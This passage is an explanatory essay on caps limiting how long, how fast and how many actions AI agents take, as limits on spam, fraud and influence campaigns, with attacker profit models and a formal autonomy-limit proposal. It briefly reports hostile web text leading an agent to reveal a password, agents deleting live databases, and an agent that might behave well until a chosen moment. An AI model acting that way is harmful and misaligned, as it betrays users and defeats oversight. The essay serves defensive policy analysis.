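# Caps on how long, how often and how many actions AI agents may take, as limits on large-scale abuse

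## What the limits count and which harms depend on scale

Caps on AI agents limit how long an agent may run, how many actions it may take and how fast, and how many copies of it one party may run at once. The people who propose them mostly have in mind abuse that works by repetition, such as sending ten million junk emails, which together do a great deal of damage though each does almost none. Web services already impose similar limits on their users, and companies that sell access to AI models publish limits too. It is less clear whether such limits curb abuse by agents, and how much they hinder people who automate large jobs for ordinary reasons.

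An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, in a loop, towards a goal someone gave it. If the goal is to find a hotel in Paris for next weekend, the agent's software sends the model the request and the contents of the current web page. The model returns an instruction, such as to click a certain button. The software clicks it and sends back the new page, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes browser agents this way. *How the agent loop works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the same cycle for agents that edit files and run commands, and calls each round trip a turn.

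The tools decide what an agent can do to anyone else. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act, for example by sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (Stein estimated use from downloads, and could not observe whether an agent then called the tool.)

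### Four caps on one mailing

A *horizon cap* limits how long an agent may work without a person stepping in. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, measure an agent's horizon in actions, in tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) or in elapsed time. Their agent spent ten days reproducing a published research result while a person checked on it once a day. Given those daily checks, a one-day cap might never have interrupted the work, but a one-hour cap would have done so repeatedly.

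A *volume cap* limits the number of actions over a long period, such as messages per day. A *rate cap* limits actions over a short period, such as requests per minute. A *concurrency cap* limits how many agents or sessions one party may run at once.

An agent that sends one email per turn, at six seconds each, would need 16 hours and 40 minutes to send 10,000 emails if no cap stopped it.

| Cap | What happens to the mailing | What the cap leaves open |
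|---|---|---|
| Horizon: 100 turns per run | The run ends after 100 emails | The owner can start another run |
| Volume: 500 emails a day | The mailing takes 20 days | All 10,000 emails still go out |
| Rate: 10 emails a minute | Nothing, since the agent already works at that pace | Up to 14,400 emails a day |
| Concurrency: one agent at a time | Ten copies could have finished in 1 hour 40 minutes; one cannot | The slower mailing goes ahead |

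Only the volume cap limits the daily total here, and it only spreads the mailing over twenty days. That can still matter a good deal if the mail service is likely to block the account before the twenty days are up. The horizon cap is weaker than it looks because it counts turns rather than emails. A model can request several tool calls in one turn, and a single call might address many recipients.

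### How a limiter counts

A limiter is the program that enforces a rate or volume cap. It keeps a record for each caller. When a request arrives, it checks the record, accepts or refuses the request, and updates the record. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) compares the common methods.

With a *fixed window*, the limiter divides time into blocks, say calendar minutes, and keeps one counter per caller. It adds one for every request it accepts, refuses requests once the counter reaches the limit, and resets the counter when the next block starts. This takes few computing resources, but a burst that straddles two blocks can use both allowances, so up to double the limit may pass within a short time.

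A *sliding window* closes that gap. The limiter stores the time of each accepted request. When a new request arrives, it discards every entry older than the window and counts the rest, so no sixty-second period can contain more accepted requests than the limit. This takes more memory than a fixed window. For a million callers with a limit of 100 requests each, Guan calculates 800 megabytes, compared with 16 for the fixed window.

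A *token bucket* works more like an allowance. (These tokens are permits, and have nothing to do with the tokens of text above.) Each caller has a bucket that holds a maximum number of permits and refills at a steady rate, and every request uses one up. When a request arrives, the limiter first computes

permits = min(capacity, permits left + seconds elapsed × refill rate)

and accepts the request if at least one permit is there. Say the capacity is 5 and the bucket gains one permit every ten seconds. An agent that opens with seven requests at once gets five through and has two refused. Thirty seconds later the bucket holds three permits, so of four new requests three pass. The agent then waits ninety seconds, long enough for nine permits, but the bucket stops filling at five. Over any stretch of *T* seconds at most 5 + *T*/10 requests can pass, which comes to 365 in an hour. The capacity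 governs bursts, and the refill rate governs nearly everything else. Someone who sends steadily for a week will barely notice the capacity.

A concurrency limiter counts requests in progress, and frees a place when one finishes.

Guan reports a rule of thumb from engineers at the payments company Stripe that rate limiters are appropriate where users can change their pace without affecting the outcome. The rule is sensible for protecting a server but less reassuring as a defence against abuse, because a patient spammer can slow down without affecting the outcome about as easily as a payroll department can.

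### The counted unit

A limit of 500 emails a day is unclear unless it specifies whose emails count toward the 500. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, separates a limit into the amount, the thing measured (requests, bytes or simultaneous requests), the time window, and the "partition", meaning the user, application or resource to which the allowance belongs. The partition is the *counted unit*. One sample policy in the draft combines a rate cap of 100 requests a minute with a volume cap of 1,000 requests a day. A caller sending 100 requests a minute would use up the day's allowance in ten minutes.

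A cap is easy to evade if the unit it counts is too small. Under a daily limit of 500 emails per account, a person with twenty accounts can send 10,000 a day, and using many accounts is the standard way around caps. Counting too large a unit restricts bystanders as well. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) notes that limits work inefficiently when independent clients share one quota, as the staff of an office might if a website counts by network address.

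Designers therefore combine units. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for how agents reach business software, requires limits for each combination of access credential and network address, partly to prevent someone with a stolen credential from quickly copying a database. It also recommends separate quotas per application, per customer workspace and per tool, with smaller quotas for resource-intensive operations.

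Model providers, the companies that run the models agents call, count many users' activity together. OpenAI sets its limits by organisation and by project, and explicitly not by user. If a business builds a writing assistant on OpenAI's models and serves a million people with it, they all count as one organisation, and the total does not reveal a single spammer among them. OpenAI asks such businesses to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, with a hard stop or a manual review above it, and to consider reserving bulk processing and automated social media posting for trusted customers.

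### Where a cap can sit

The model provider can impose a cap. It receives the text of every request and knows which organisation pays, but it generally does not see what the customer's software does next, so it cannot tell whether a drafted email went to one address or a thousand. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found rate limiting in commercial use at all four providers surveyed (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon). Ansari then assessed it against twelve kinds of adversary, one for each combination of three capability levels and four roles, such as end user or developer. Coverage was adequate for two kinds, partial for four and not applicable to the other six. These ratings concern commercial providers, and a person who runs an openly downloadable model on their own hardware is not subject to a provider's cap.

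The agent software, the program that runs the loop, can also enforce a cap. It can track the task most closely because every tool call passes through it and it can count specific actions, such as emails sent. *RATION* (2026) describes software that uses a model to extract limits from the user's request and keeps per-call limits separate from totals across calls. For example, "Spend at most 200 euros on each ticket" would set a per-call limit, and "send no more than fifty invitations" would set a total.

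These caps are a weak limit on abuse because whoever operates the software usually controls the setting. Anthropic lets developers cap an agent by turns or by money spent, and both options default to no limit. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a loop that stops with an error once it exceeds its maximum number of turns. Such settings protect an operator against a runaway agent, but an operator who wants to send spam has no reason to use them.

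The last is the receiving platform, such as the mail system, social network or shop where the agent acts. Its operator can see everything that arrives, whichever model or agent software produced it, and receives complaints from the people affected. The operator cannot see the instructions behind an action or what the same sender is doing elsewhere.

Published limits differ widely between these places. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, as of December 2026, allows 4,000, 10,000 or 13,000 requests a minute to its most capable general model, Claude Fable 5.2, depending on the customer's tier. This is a *tiered cap*, which rises with an account's age, verification or record. Anthropic also limits text. On the lowest standard tier, the model may write 100,000 tokens a minute, which at 200 tokens per email is 500 emails a minute, or the whole mailing in twenty minutes. Customers who can wait longer can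 submit up to 100,000 requests in a single batch, and the mailing would take up a tenth of that. Except for batches, Anthropic also limits how sharply usage may rise from one minute to the next. It caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 by tier, and this is the closest of its limits to a volume cap.

These limits have changed quickly. Using documentation saved in May 2026, Ansari recorded limits of 50 requests a minute on Anthropic's lowest tier and 4,000 on its highest. The lowest standard tier now allows 4,000, although Anthropic may start new customers on an evaluation tier with smaller limits, which it describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

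GitHub, which hosts software projects, is at the other extreme. Under the defaults in its *Safe Outputs*, a coding agent in an automated workflow may, in each run, open one issue (an entry in a project's list of problems), post one comment, propose one set of code changes and attach ten comments to lines of code under review. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* adds a default timeout of 20 minutes, a default limit of one agent job at a time per AI engine, and an optional limit on how often each user may start a run. If that limit is five runs an hour, as in GitHub's example, and each run posts one comment, a user's agents could post at most 120 comments a day. The stated worry is accidental growth. If a workflow starts three agents, each of those starts three more, and so on, the fifth generation has 243 agents. Project owners can raise most of these limits, and by default the per-user limit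 exempts people with write access.

Much of the gap exists because the companies count different things. A request to a model doesn't affect other people until someone acts on the answer, while a comment takes up the time of the person who has to read it. OpenAI's example of the abuse its rate limits prevent is an attacker who floods its servers. Limits set for that purpose can be far too high to hinder someone who is flooding inboxes.

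### Harms that need repetition and harms that do not

A *scale-dependent harm* comes mainly from the number of acts, each of which does little or looks harmless. Four kinds of abuse come up most often. Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging, usually meant to sell something or draw people to a harmful page. Fraud is deceiving people to get money or other valuables. Credential stuffing is using software to try usernames and passwords leaked from one service on the login pages of others, in case people reused them. An influence campaign is coordinated posting from accounts that hide who runs them, meant to shift opinion or make a view look more popular than it is.

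The labels are less useful for judging caps than what each abuse needs in order to work.

| What the abuse needs | Examples | Caps that bear on it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Many short, independent acts | Spam, credential stuffing, mass-mailed fraud | Volume and rate caps |
| Long contact with one victim | Romance and investment fraud | Horizon caps; concurrency caps if one party works many victims |
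| Many coordinated identities | Influence campaigns, fake reviews | Concurrency caps, and any cap that counts people rather than accounts |

Each spam email succeeds or fails separately, so a cap that halves their number should roughly halve the harm, provided the spammer cannot pick better targets in response. A romance fraud may take months but involve fewer messages a day than an ordinary friendship, so a daily message limit will rarely affect it. In an influence campaign, each account can post at a normal human pace, and the harm comes from one party running several hundred accounts.

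Limits on how much an agent can do are appealing partly because checking content works badly against large-scale abuse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that content filters and refusals work best when misuse is a single harmful request, and much less well when harm builds up over a long sequence of actions. Its example is an agent that gives advice on money or health and gradually steers the user's beliefs through emphasis and timing. A filter that checks one message at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. Harm can also occur without malice. Stein suggests that agents able to browse and make calls could flood government websites or emergency lines designed for human use, but describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far.

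Other harms take only one action. Stein cites agents that deleted live databases by mistake, and Shapira and colleagues showed that hostile text on a web page could lead an agent to give away a password. Even a cap of one action a day would allow either. Preventing them requires permissions, approvals or refusals.

### Misuse against use

When harm comes from repetition, counting actions does not distinguish abuse from legitimate work. A spammer and a water company warning customers about a burst main may both send 10,000 messages. The company's mailing is *bulk automation*, lawful automated work in large quantities, and a cap low enough to change what the spammer does (a *binding cap*) may restrict the company too.

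In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell use the term "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" for the problem that measures against misuse can also hinder beneficial use. They divide misuse into stages in which someone gains access to a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces consequences. Measures at the early stages tend to be blunter and to hinder more beneficial use. By that reasoning, a cap at the model provider should hinder more legitimate work for each bit of abuse it prevents than a cap at the mail system, because it slows translation and bookkeeping as well as spam.

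Anderljung and Hazell prefer later measures where these suffice. They think restrictions on access are most warranted when the potential harm is especially severe, when other measures work poorly alone, or when the restriction can be targeted. A single spam run or batch of fake reviews is seldom that severe, so the case for caps depends heavily on targeting. Anthropic also aims for this, designing its limits to prevent abuse "while minimizing impact on common customer usage patterns". *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) treats this as unsolved for agents. It reports that quotas that adapt to consumption keep services available but reduce the quality of the work and need careful tuning, and that nobody has yet shown how to coordinate them across agents and tools without brittle limits.

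The trade-off gets worse the more the two groups' needs overlap. If spam is only profitable at several thousand messages a day and nearly all honest senders need fewer than 200, a cap of 500 stops the spam and blocks few honest senders. If the spammer and the water company both need 10,000, no cap can stop one without stopping the other, so whoever sets the cap has to look at something besides the count.

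## Economic models of what a cap does to an attacker's profit

An attacker who is after money will keep operating under a cap as long as each account earns more than it costs. Besides the cap, an account's profit depends mainly on its price, how long it survives and how much an average message earns.

### Profit per account

Suppose an attacker buys an account for *a* dollars and sends *q* messages a day, the most that the platform allows. The account works for *L* days before the platform blocks it, so it sends *q* × *L* messages in all. Each message costs *c* to write and send. It succeeds with probability *p*, and a success is worth *v*, so the average message brings in *p* × *v* and leaves a margin of *p* × *v* − *c*. Over its lifetime the account makes

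profit = q × L × (p × v − c) − a

Setting the profit to zero and solving for *q* gives the cap at which the attacker breaks even:

break-even cap = a / (L × (p × v − c))

At the break-even cap, an account earns back exactly its purchase price over its lifetime. A tighter cap makes buying accounts unprofitable, while a looser one makes every account profitable and gives the attacker a reason to buy more. The break-even cap is higher when accounts are expensive, which lets a platform allow other users more activity. It is lower when accounts last longer or earn more profit per message. If the average message brings in less than it costs, the attacker loses money at any volume and the platform needs no cap. The same calculation applies to posts or login attempts.

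If the average message brings in $0.10 and costs $0.0375, the attacker's margin is $0.0625 per message. If each account lasts ten days and costs $0.26, the attacker breaks even at a cap of 0.42 messages per account per day, or about two every five days. If each account costs $4.93, the break-even cap is about eight a day. Few messaging services could impose the lower cap and keep their users.

A more realistic cap of 50 messages a day leaves this attacker most of the profit. Each account sends 500 messages before the platform blocks it, so a campaign of a million messages needs 2,000 accounts. These cost $520 at the lower price and $9,860 at the higher one, while the messages make a profit of $62,500 before the cost of accounts. The accounts therefore add about $0.0005 or $0.01 to the cost of each message. In general, a cap per account works rather like a charge of *a* / (*q* × *L*) on each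 message, where *a* is the price of an account, *q* is the daily cap and *L* is the number of days an account lasts before it is blocked.

### What a fake account costs

The two account prices in that example are real averages for the United States and Japan. They come from an index that the University of Cambridge described in *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone to check that a person is registering. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes, and the index tracks their prices on more than 500 platforms. The averages below cover July 2024 to July 2025. The last two columns use the same assumed margin and lifetime as the example.

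| Market | Average price of one verification | Break-even cap, messages a day | Added cost per message at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | 0.13 | $0.0002 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 0.16 | $0.0002 |
| United States | $0.26 | 0.42 | $0.0005 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 | 1.6 | $0.002 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 5.2 | $0.006 |
| Japan | $4.93 | 7.9 | $0.01 |

For a cap of 50 a day to break even, an account would have to cost $31.25, more than six times the Japanese price.

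A verification is only part of what an account costs, and some verifications fail. When the Cambridge team tried to register fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with numbers from one large vendor and over 90% with numbers from another. At the average American price and the 21% success rate, a buyer who also had to pay for failures would spend about $1.24 per success, which raises the break-even cap to two messages a day. The vendors' success rates differed largely because of the type of SIM. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms recognise and refuse them, while a physical SIM looks like any other customer's.

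The team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. It thinks high prices probably suppress malicious activity, though this cannot be established from prices alone. Governments can also restrict supply. By September 2025, after Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications but still sold those for other countries. Buyers are unlikely to face shortages elsewhere, since vendors keep millions of verifications in stock for the United States and Britain.

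### One owner, many accounts

Buying 2,000 accounts to get 2,000 allowances is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party uses many accounts to pose as many parties. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which concerns peer-to-peer systems. These systems keep copies of a file on several strangers' computers in case some are unreliable, but this precaution fails if one person is posing as all the strangers.

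Douceur considered a computer that knows others only through the messages they send, with no trusted body to confirm who they are. Two strangers can directly prove to it that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same minute. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so anyone with ten times that participant's resources can pass as ten people. If the tests happen at different times, an attacker can reuse the same resources for each one and create an unlimited number of false identities.

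Letting existing members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem, because an attacker with enough false identities to provide the required vouchers can admit as many more as they like. Even an attacker with few resources can gain several identities if members run their tests at different times. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under conditions that no large system could meet.

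A social network or mail service has a central authority, the company that runs it, so Douceur's result does not rule out a cap per person. But the result helps explain why checking phone numbers works poorly. A verification code proves that the applicant controls a number at that moment, and the number can then be used for another check. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says that one SIM card can be used for hundreds of platforms.

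Properly certifying that each person receives only one identity is harder. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for doing this. In practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive at scale. Identity schemes that make an additional account costly or impossible would change *a* in the formula.

With a cap of 50 messages a day per account, the attacker in the example sends a million messages and makes a profit of over $50,000 at any account price in the table. If the platform could apply the same cap to each person instead, and keep that person out after the first block, the attacker would send 500 messages and make $31.25 before paying for the account.

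AI makes this weakness more important because an agent can do much of the work of running the 2,000 accounts. People used to have to do that work, and their labour was part of *c*. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that one agent completed abusive phone tasks in 58 seconds on average, compared with 78 for a person.

### Blocking accounts sooner

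The formula multiplies the cap by the account lifetime, so halving either has the same effect on profit. Goodman and Rounthwaite made a similar argument about mail services in *Stopping Outgoing Spam* (2004). They argued that a service does not have to challenge every message, because the average cost to a spammer over an account's life need only exceed the spammer's profit. Blocking also has the advantage of targeting accounts the platform believes to be abusive, whereas a cap applies to everyone.

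Suppose the platform keeps the cap of 50 a day but blocks abusive accounts after one day instead of ten. An account bought at the Japanese price then earns $3.13 but costs $4.93, so the attacker gives up. An account bought at the American price still makes a profit of $2.87. To make those accounts unprofitable, the platform would need to block them within a day and limit them to about four messages.

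Defenders can sometimes act much faster than that. In 2008 researchers watched a network of hijacked computers sending spam and checked when each computer appeared on a widely used blocklist. Most were already listed, and the median delay for those added later was an hour and a half. When blocking is that fast, a daily cap matters less than the formula suggests, because the sender can use up the whole day's allowance in the first hour unless a rate cap spreads the messages out.

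A bigger complication is that an account's lifetime may depend on the cap. Suppose one recipient in a hundred complains, and the platform blocks an account after five complaints. The account then sends about 500 messages whether the cap is 50 a day or 500. The tighter cap makes it last ten days instead of one, but the profit is the same. A cap reduces profit if the platform finds abusive accounts after a certain time rather than a certain number of messages, for instance through a weekly review. Platforms presumably do some of each, so the formula with a fixed lifetime *L* gives an upper estimate of how much tightening a cap reduces profit.

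### What spam earned when someone measured it

The assumed yield of $0.10 per message is very high for ordinary spam. The best measurement of spam's yield comes from the same researchers who watched the blocklist. They had infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) whose central servers sent orders through intermediate machines to the computers that mailed the spam. The researchers ran eight of the intermediate machines and changed some of the orders so that links in the spam led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. The copy recorded when a visitor tried to check out, then returned an error.

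Over 26 days the botnet tried to send 347.6 million of these emails. Mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something. Counting each attempt as a sale, the researchers estimated revenue of $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million emails. Spammers for hire charged nearly $80 per million at the time. Because anyone paying that price would have lost money, the researchers suspected that Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves. They also warned against applying the rates they measured to other campaigns.

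At that yield, even modest caps would have made the emails unprofitable. If sending were free and each account cost $0.26 and lasted ten days, an attacker would have to send about 3,300 emails a day from each account to break even. Under a cap of 500 a day, each account would bring in four cents over its lifetime.

Storm used hijacked machines instead of purchased accounts, but these were not free either. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, a later article on the economics of attacks, cites a market price of $100 to $180 per thousand compromised machines, so between 10 and 18 cents each. A machine that sent 21,000 emails a day, which one British internet provider observed as the average for its exploited customers in 2004, would have repaid that in about a day at Storm's yield. At 500 a day it would have taken nearly a month at best. (The figures come from different years, so they are only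 a rough guide.)

Caps therefore look much more effective against bulk spam of this kind than against the campaign in the worked example, but the advantage disappears quickly as yields rise. If a better-written email succeeded seven times as often as Storm's and still cost nothing to send, spamming would be profitable even under a cap of 500 a day on $0.26 accounts. At a hundred times Storm's yield, the break-even cap falls to 33 a day.

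Cheaper AI has a more limited effect on campaigns that are already profitable. In the worked example, cutting *c* from $0.0375 to nothing raises the margin by 60% and lowers the break-even cap on American accounts from 0.42 messages a day to 0.26. The larger effect is to make some unprofitable campaigns profitable. A fraud that brings in $0.03 per message loses money when each message costs $0.0375. If the cost falls to $0.01, the fraud makes $0.02 per message, and a platform that previously needed no cap against it would need one of about 1.3 messages a day.

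### Choosing whom to contact

So far the attacker has contacted people more or less at random. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, considers an attacker who chooses. Some fraction *d* of the population is "viable", meaning that an attack on them would yield a net gain *G*. An attack on anyone else loses its cost *C*. Attacking everyone pays only if

d > C / (G + C)

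If one person in a hundred is viable, for example, the gain from a success must exceed 99 times the cost of an attack.

Herley applies this to the emails that promise a share of a stolen African fortune. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but answering those who reply takes hours of work, so the attack effectively starts with the reply. Most people who reply to a plausible story eventually realise it is a scam, and the scammer's work is wasted. An absurd story puts these people off before they reply. On one website that collects such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% named a different West African country, even though many readers associate Nigeria with this fraud.

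Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. It suggests that inexperienced scammers may just be copying the familiar story, while a smaller number of better emails make most of the money. That seems a fair criticism of Herley's explanation for why scammers mention Nigeria, but it doesn't change the calculation of how the cost of handling replies affects a scammer's profit.

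AI changes this arithmetic mainly by making replies cheap. Herley gives the example of a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attack and succeeds once in a thousand. That money pays for 500 attacks, so the scammer has about a 60% chance of running out before finding a victim. If an agent could handle each conversation for $0.20 with the same success rate, $10,000 would pay for 50,000 attacks and yield about 50 victims. The scammer would also have less reason to frighten off doubtful prospects. A cap on opening messages would reduce that reason further, because openings would be scarce while conversations stayed cheap. Scammers would probably respond by writing more convincing openings.

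Attackers' ability to choose their targets is another reason that halving their messages may not halve the harm. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker shown one viable and one non-viable person can pick out the viable one 90% of the time. This attacker can reach 82% of the viable people while contacting only 18% of the others. If a tenth of the population is viable, that means contacting about a quarter of the population. A cap that removed three quarters of the messages might therefore spare fewer than a fifth of the victims.

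Such accuracy is hard to achieve when victims are rare, because the attacker must find some to learn how to recognize them. Herley calculates that a tenfold fall in the share of people who are viable victims can produce a thousandfold fall in the number found. A cap might slow this learning, but an attacker who can buy more accounts can run more trials.

*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* adds a constraint that the profit formula leaves out. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible route. Each mule can be used only once or twice. If a gang is limited by how many mules it can recruit, *v* falls as it finds more victims, and neither a message cap nor a cheaper model changes its income much.

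### Charging senders in computing time

People debated an idea closely related to the volume cap long before AI agents. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed requiring a moderately hard calculation for every email. The sender's computer solves a puzzle based on the message, the time and the recipient's address, and attaches the answer. The recipient's mail program discards the email if the answer is wrong or out of date. They suggested that solving the puzzle might take ten seconds and checking the answer a hundredth of a second. Solving puzzles in bulk must also not reduce the work per puzzle, so a thousand emails require about a thousand times the work of one.

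This "proof of work" raises *c* and also caps how many emails each computer can send. At ten seconds per email, one machine running one puzzle at a time can send at most 8,640 a day. Dwork and Naor saw that this would also obstruct legitimate bulk mail, so they proposed a secret shortcut to the puzzle. A central authority and its agents would hold the shortcut and process approved mailings for a fee. Recipients could also exempt friends and mailing lists.

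Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle for each email would need to be to deter spammers. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost at most a dollar a day, including electricity and connection, and that the spammer would want a dollar of profit on top. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email and might be able to again. At that price, a spammer would need to send 2,000 emails per machine per day to earn the two dollars, so each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds.

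Spammers could also steal the computing time. Laurie and Clayton supposed that spammers controlled a million hijacked machines and that the aim was to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email. Each machine would then have to be limited to 250 emails per day, so each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. To see how much usage varied, Laurie and Clayton examined one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Most would have been unaffected, since 93.5% of the senders sent fewer than 60 emails. With emails counted by the day, a scheme with the headroom they had calculated would have obstructed 1.56% of customers under the stricter limit and 0.62% under the looser one. Counting by the hour would have raised those figures to 13% and 5% of legitimate users, because spammers'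 machines can solve puzzles all night while many people switch on a computer shortly before using it.

Adam Back, who had independently invented a similar puzzle system called hashcash, objected that a scheme could require a puzzle for only the first email between strangers. Laurie (2004) replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* that this might change the calculations but would add many complications. He said that he and Clayton had wanted to test proof of work on its own.

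Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), kept their estimates but varied the puzzle's difficulty by sender. New senders and those recently caught spamming would face a hard puzzle, and senders with a clean record an easy one. Liu cited industry figures that computers never seen before sent 30% of email, and that over 95% of this was malicious, so a hard puzzle for newcomers would fall mostly on spammers. Liu argued that the scheme would work even if spammers' costs were ten or twenty times lower than everyone else's. However, it assumes that mail services can detect a hijacked computer within minutes, before it has sent much email using easy puzzles. The scheme therefore needs a short *L* as well as a high *c* in the profit formula.

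Laurie and Clayton seem to have been right that requiring the same work for every message cannot stop abuse without also stopping legitimate mail, and higher profits per message strengthen their case. On their estimate that a machine costs a dollar a day, sending messages with a margin of $0.0625 each would remain profitable until the machine was limited to 16 a day. Each puzzle would then have to take an hour and a half, and the average legitimate computer of 2004 could not have sent its mail at that rate. Liu's proposal is more promising because it requires different amounts of work from different senders, much as a tiered cap sets different limits for different users.

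### Attackers with a budget

Some attackers do not need a profit. A government that runs an influence campaign may be willing to lose money on every post, so there is no break-even cap to find. It does have a budget, and a cap can reduce what the budget buys. With *B* dollars to spend, the number of messages is

messages = B / (c + a / (q × L))

At $0.0375 per message, an attacker with $100,000 could send 2.67 million messages if accounts were free. If each account is capped at 50 messages a day and lasts ten days, buying accounts at the American price reduces this total by 1.4%, and at the Japanese price by 21%. If AI brought the cost of a message down to $0.001, the same budget would pay for 100 million messages with free accounts, but only 66 million with American accounts and 9 million with Japanese ones.

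Cheap AI widens a fraudster's profit margin, which makes a given cap easier to absorb. For a campaign with a fixed budget, accounts become the main expense, so the cap removes a larger share of the messages, although the campaign still sends far more than it could before AI was cheap.

The Cambridge index offers some evidence that political campaigns buy accounts. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price of an account rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where a visible phone number makes a local account useful. The team found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where a campaign can use accounts from anywhere. It suspects that governments outsource some of this work but notes that they often rely on their own infrastructure, in which case the market price may be a poor guide to what an account costs them.

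## Limits on how long an agent may run: the formal argument and its tests

A cap on messages makes each account less profitable. A horizon cap, which limits how long an agent works unattended, is meant to prevent harm that a long series of actions can do but no single action would. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) formalizes this argument. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe rather than spam, so only part of the reasoning may apply to large-scale abuse.

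### Osogami's rule

Regulators often judge an AI model by the computation that went into training it. Osogami thinks this misses agents that get much of their ability from reasoning while they run. Measuring computation during use would not solve the problem, partly because an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another. Osogami would count actions instead. An agent's developers choose which actions it has, and its software can record each one, whereas nobody can observe the full state of the world it operates in.

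Developers first leave out any action that would be dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Osogami calls a sequence of the remaining actions "acceptable" if its existential risk is low, and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. An agent may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions are strongly acceptable from any starting situation. For example, the agent may take 50 actions if there is enough evidence about sequences of 49. It must then consult a person, who carefully supervises anything further. If long use shows that sequences of 50 are also strongly acceptable, the limit can rise to 51.

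The developer, or the company deploying the agent, would file three things with a regulator:

- the action space, a description of what the agent may do by itself;
- the autonomy limit, meaning the longest sequence allowed before a person intervenes, and how the developer counts it;
- safety evidence from tests and past use of shorter sequences.

The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment, with limits that vary by type of agent. The agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit. Osogami concedes that malicious operators could get around this, and relies on legal penalties to deter them. The scheme would also slow the growth of agents' autonomy, as Osogami intends.

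### Why dangerous sequences multiply

An agent with ten possible actions can produce 100,000 different sequences of five actions and a million of six. Suppose one of the sequences of five is dangerous. Twenty of the sequences of six contain it, because any of the ten actions can come before or after it (unless the dangerous sequence repeats a single action). The dangerous share therefore doubles from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000, and at 50 actions it is about one in 2,200.

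The share grows much faster if harmless actions can come between the dangerous ones. The number of sequences of length *n* that contain the five actions in the right order is then

Σ C(n, j) × 9^(n − j), summed over j from 5 to n

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* positions out of *n*. This gives 55 of the million sequences of six, and 57% of all sequences of 50.

Agents do not choose their actions at random, so these shares are not probabilities of disaster. An agent that sends newsletters may never produce the dangerous series, but an agent whose operator wants that series can produce it as soon as the limit allows. Osogami claims only that a higher limit lets an agent achieve more things, including dangerous ones, and accepts that a longer sequence is not always riskier.

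The same arithmetic makes the evidence hard to gather, because an agent choosing among ten actions at each step has 10^49 possible sequences of 49 actions, and developers can only test a sample. If *n* independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure. The result applies only to the kinds of use in the sample, so runs by honest customers are weak evidence about what a fraudster would do with the same agent.

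### The step from T − 1 to T

Osogami's argument depends on two assumptions. One is that no single action causes a catastrophe if the agent takes it from a sufficiently safe state. The other is that the first *T* − 1 actions always leave the world in such a state. If both hold, the last action cannot cause a catastrophe.

The second assumption is much harder to check. An agent might spend 49 actions collecting passwords and permissions and use them on the fiftieth, so observers of the first 49 might see no damage. Osogami says the assumptions need empirical support, and warns elsewhere that an agent could behave well until a chosen moment.

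There is also a problem with using length alone. In the mathematical version, each sequence *x* has an unknown risk score *g*(*x*), and is acceptable if the score is zero or less. The score cannot differ between two sequences by more than the distance between them:

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

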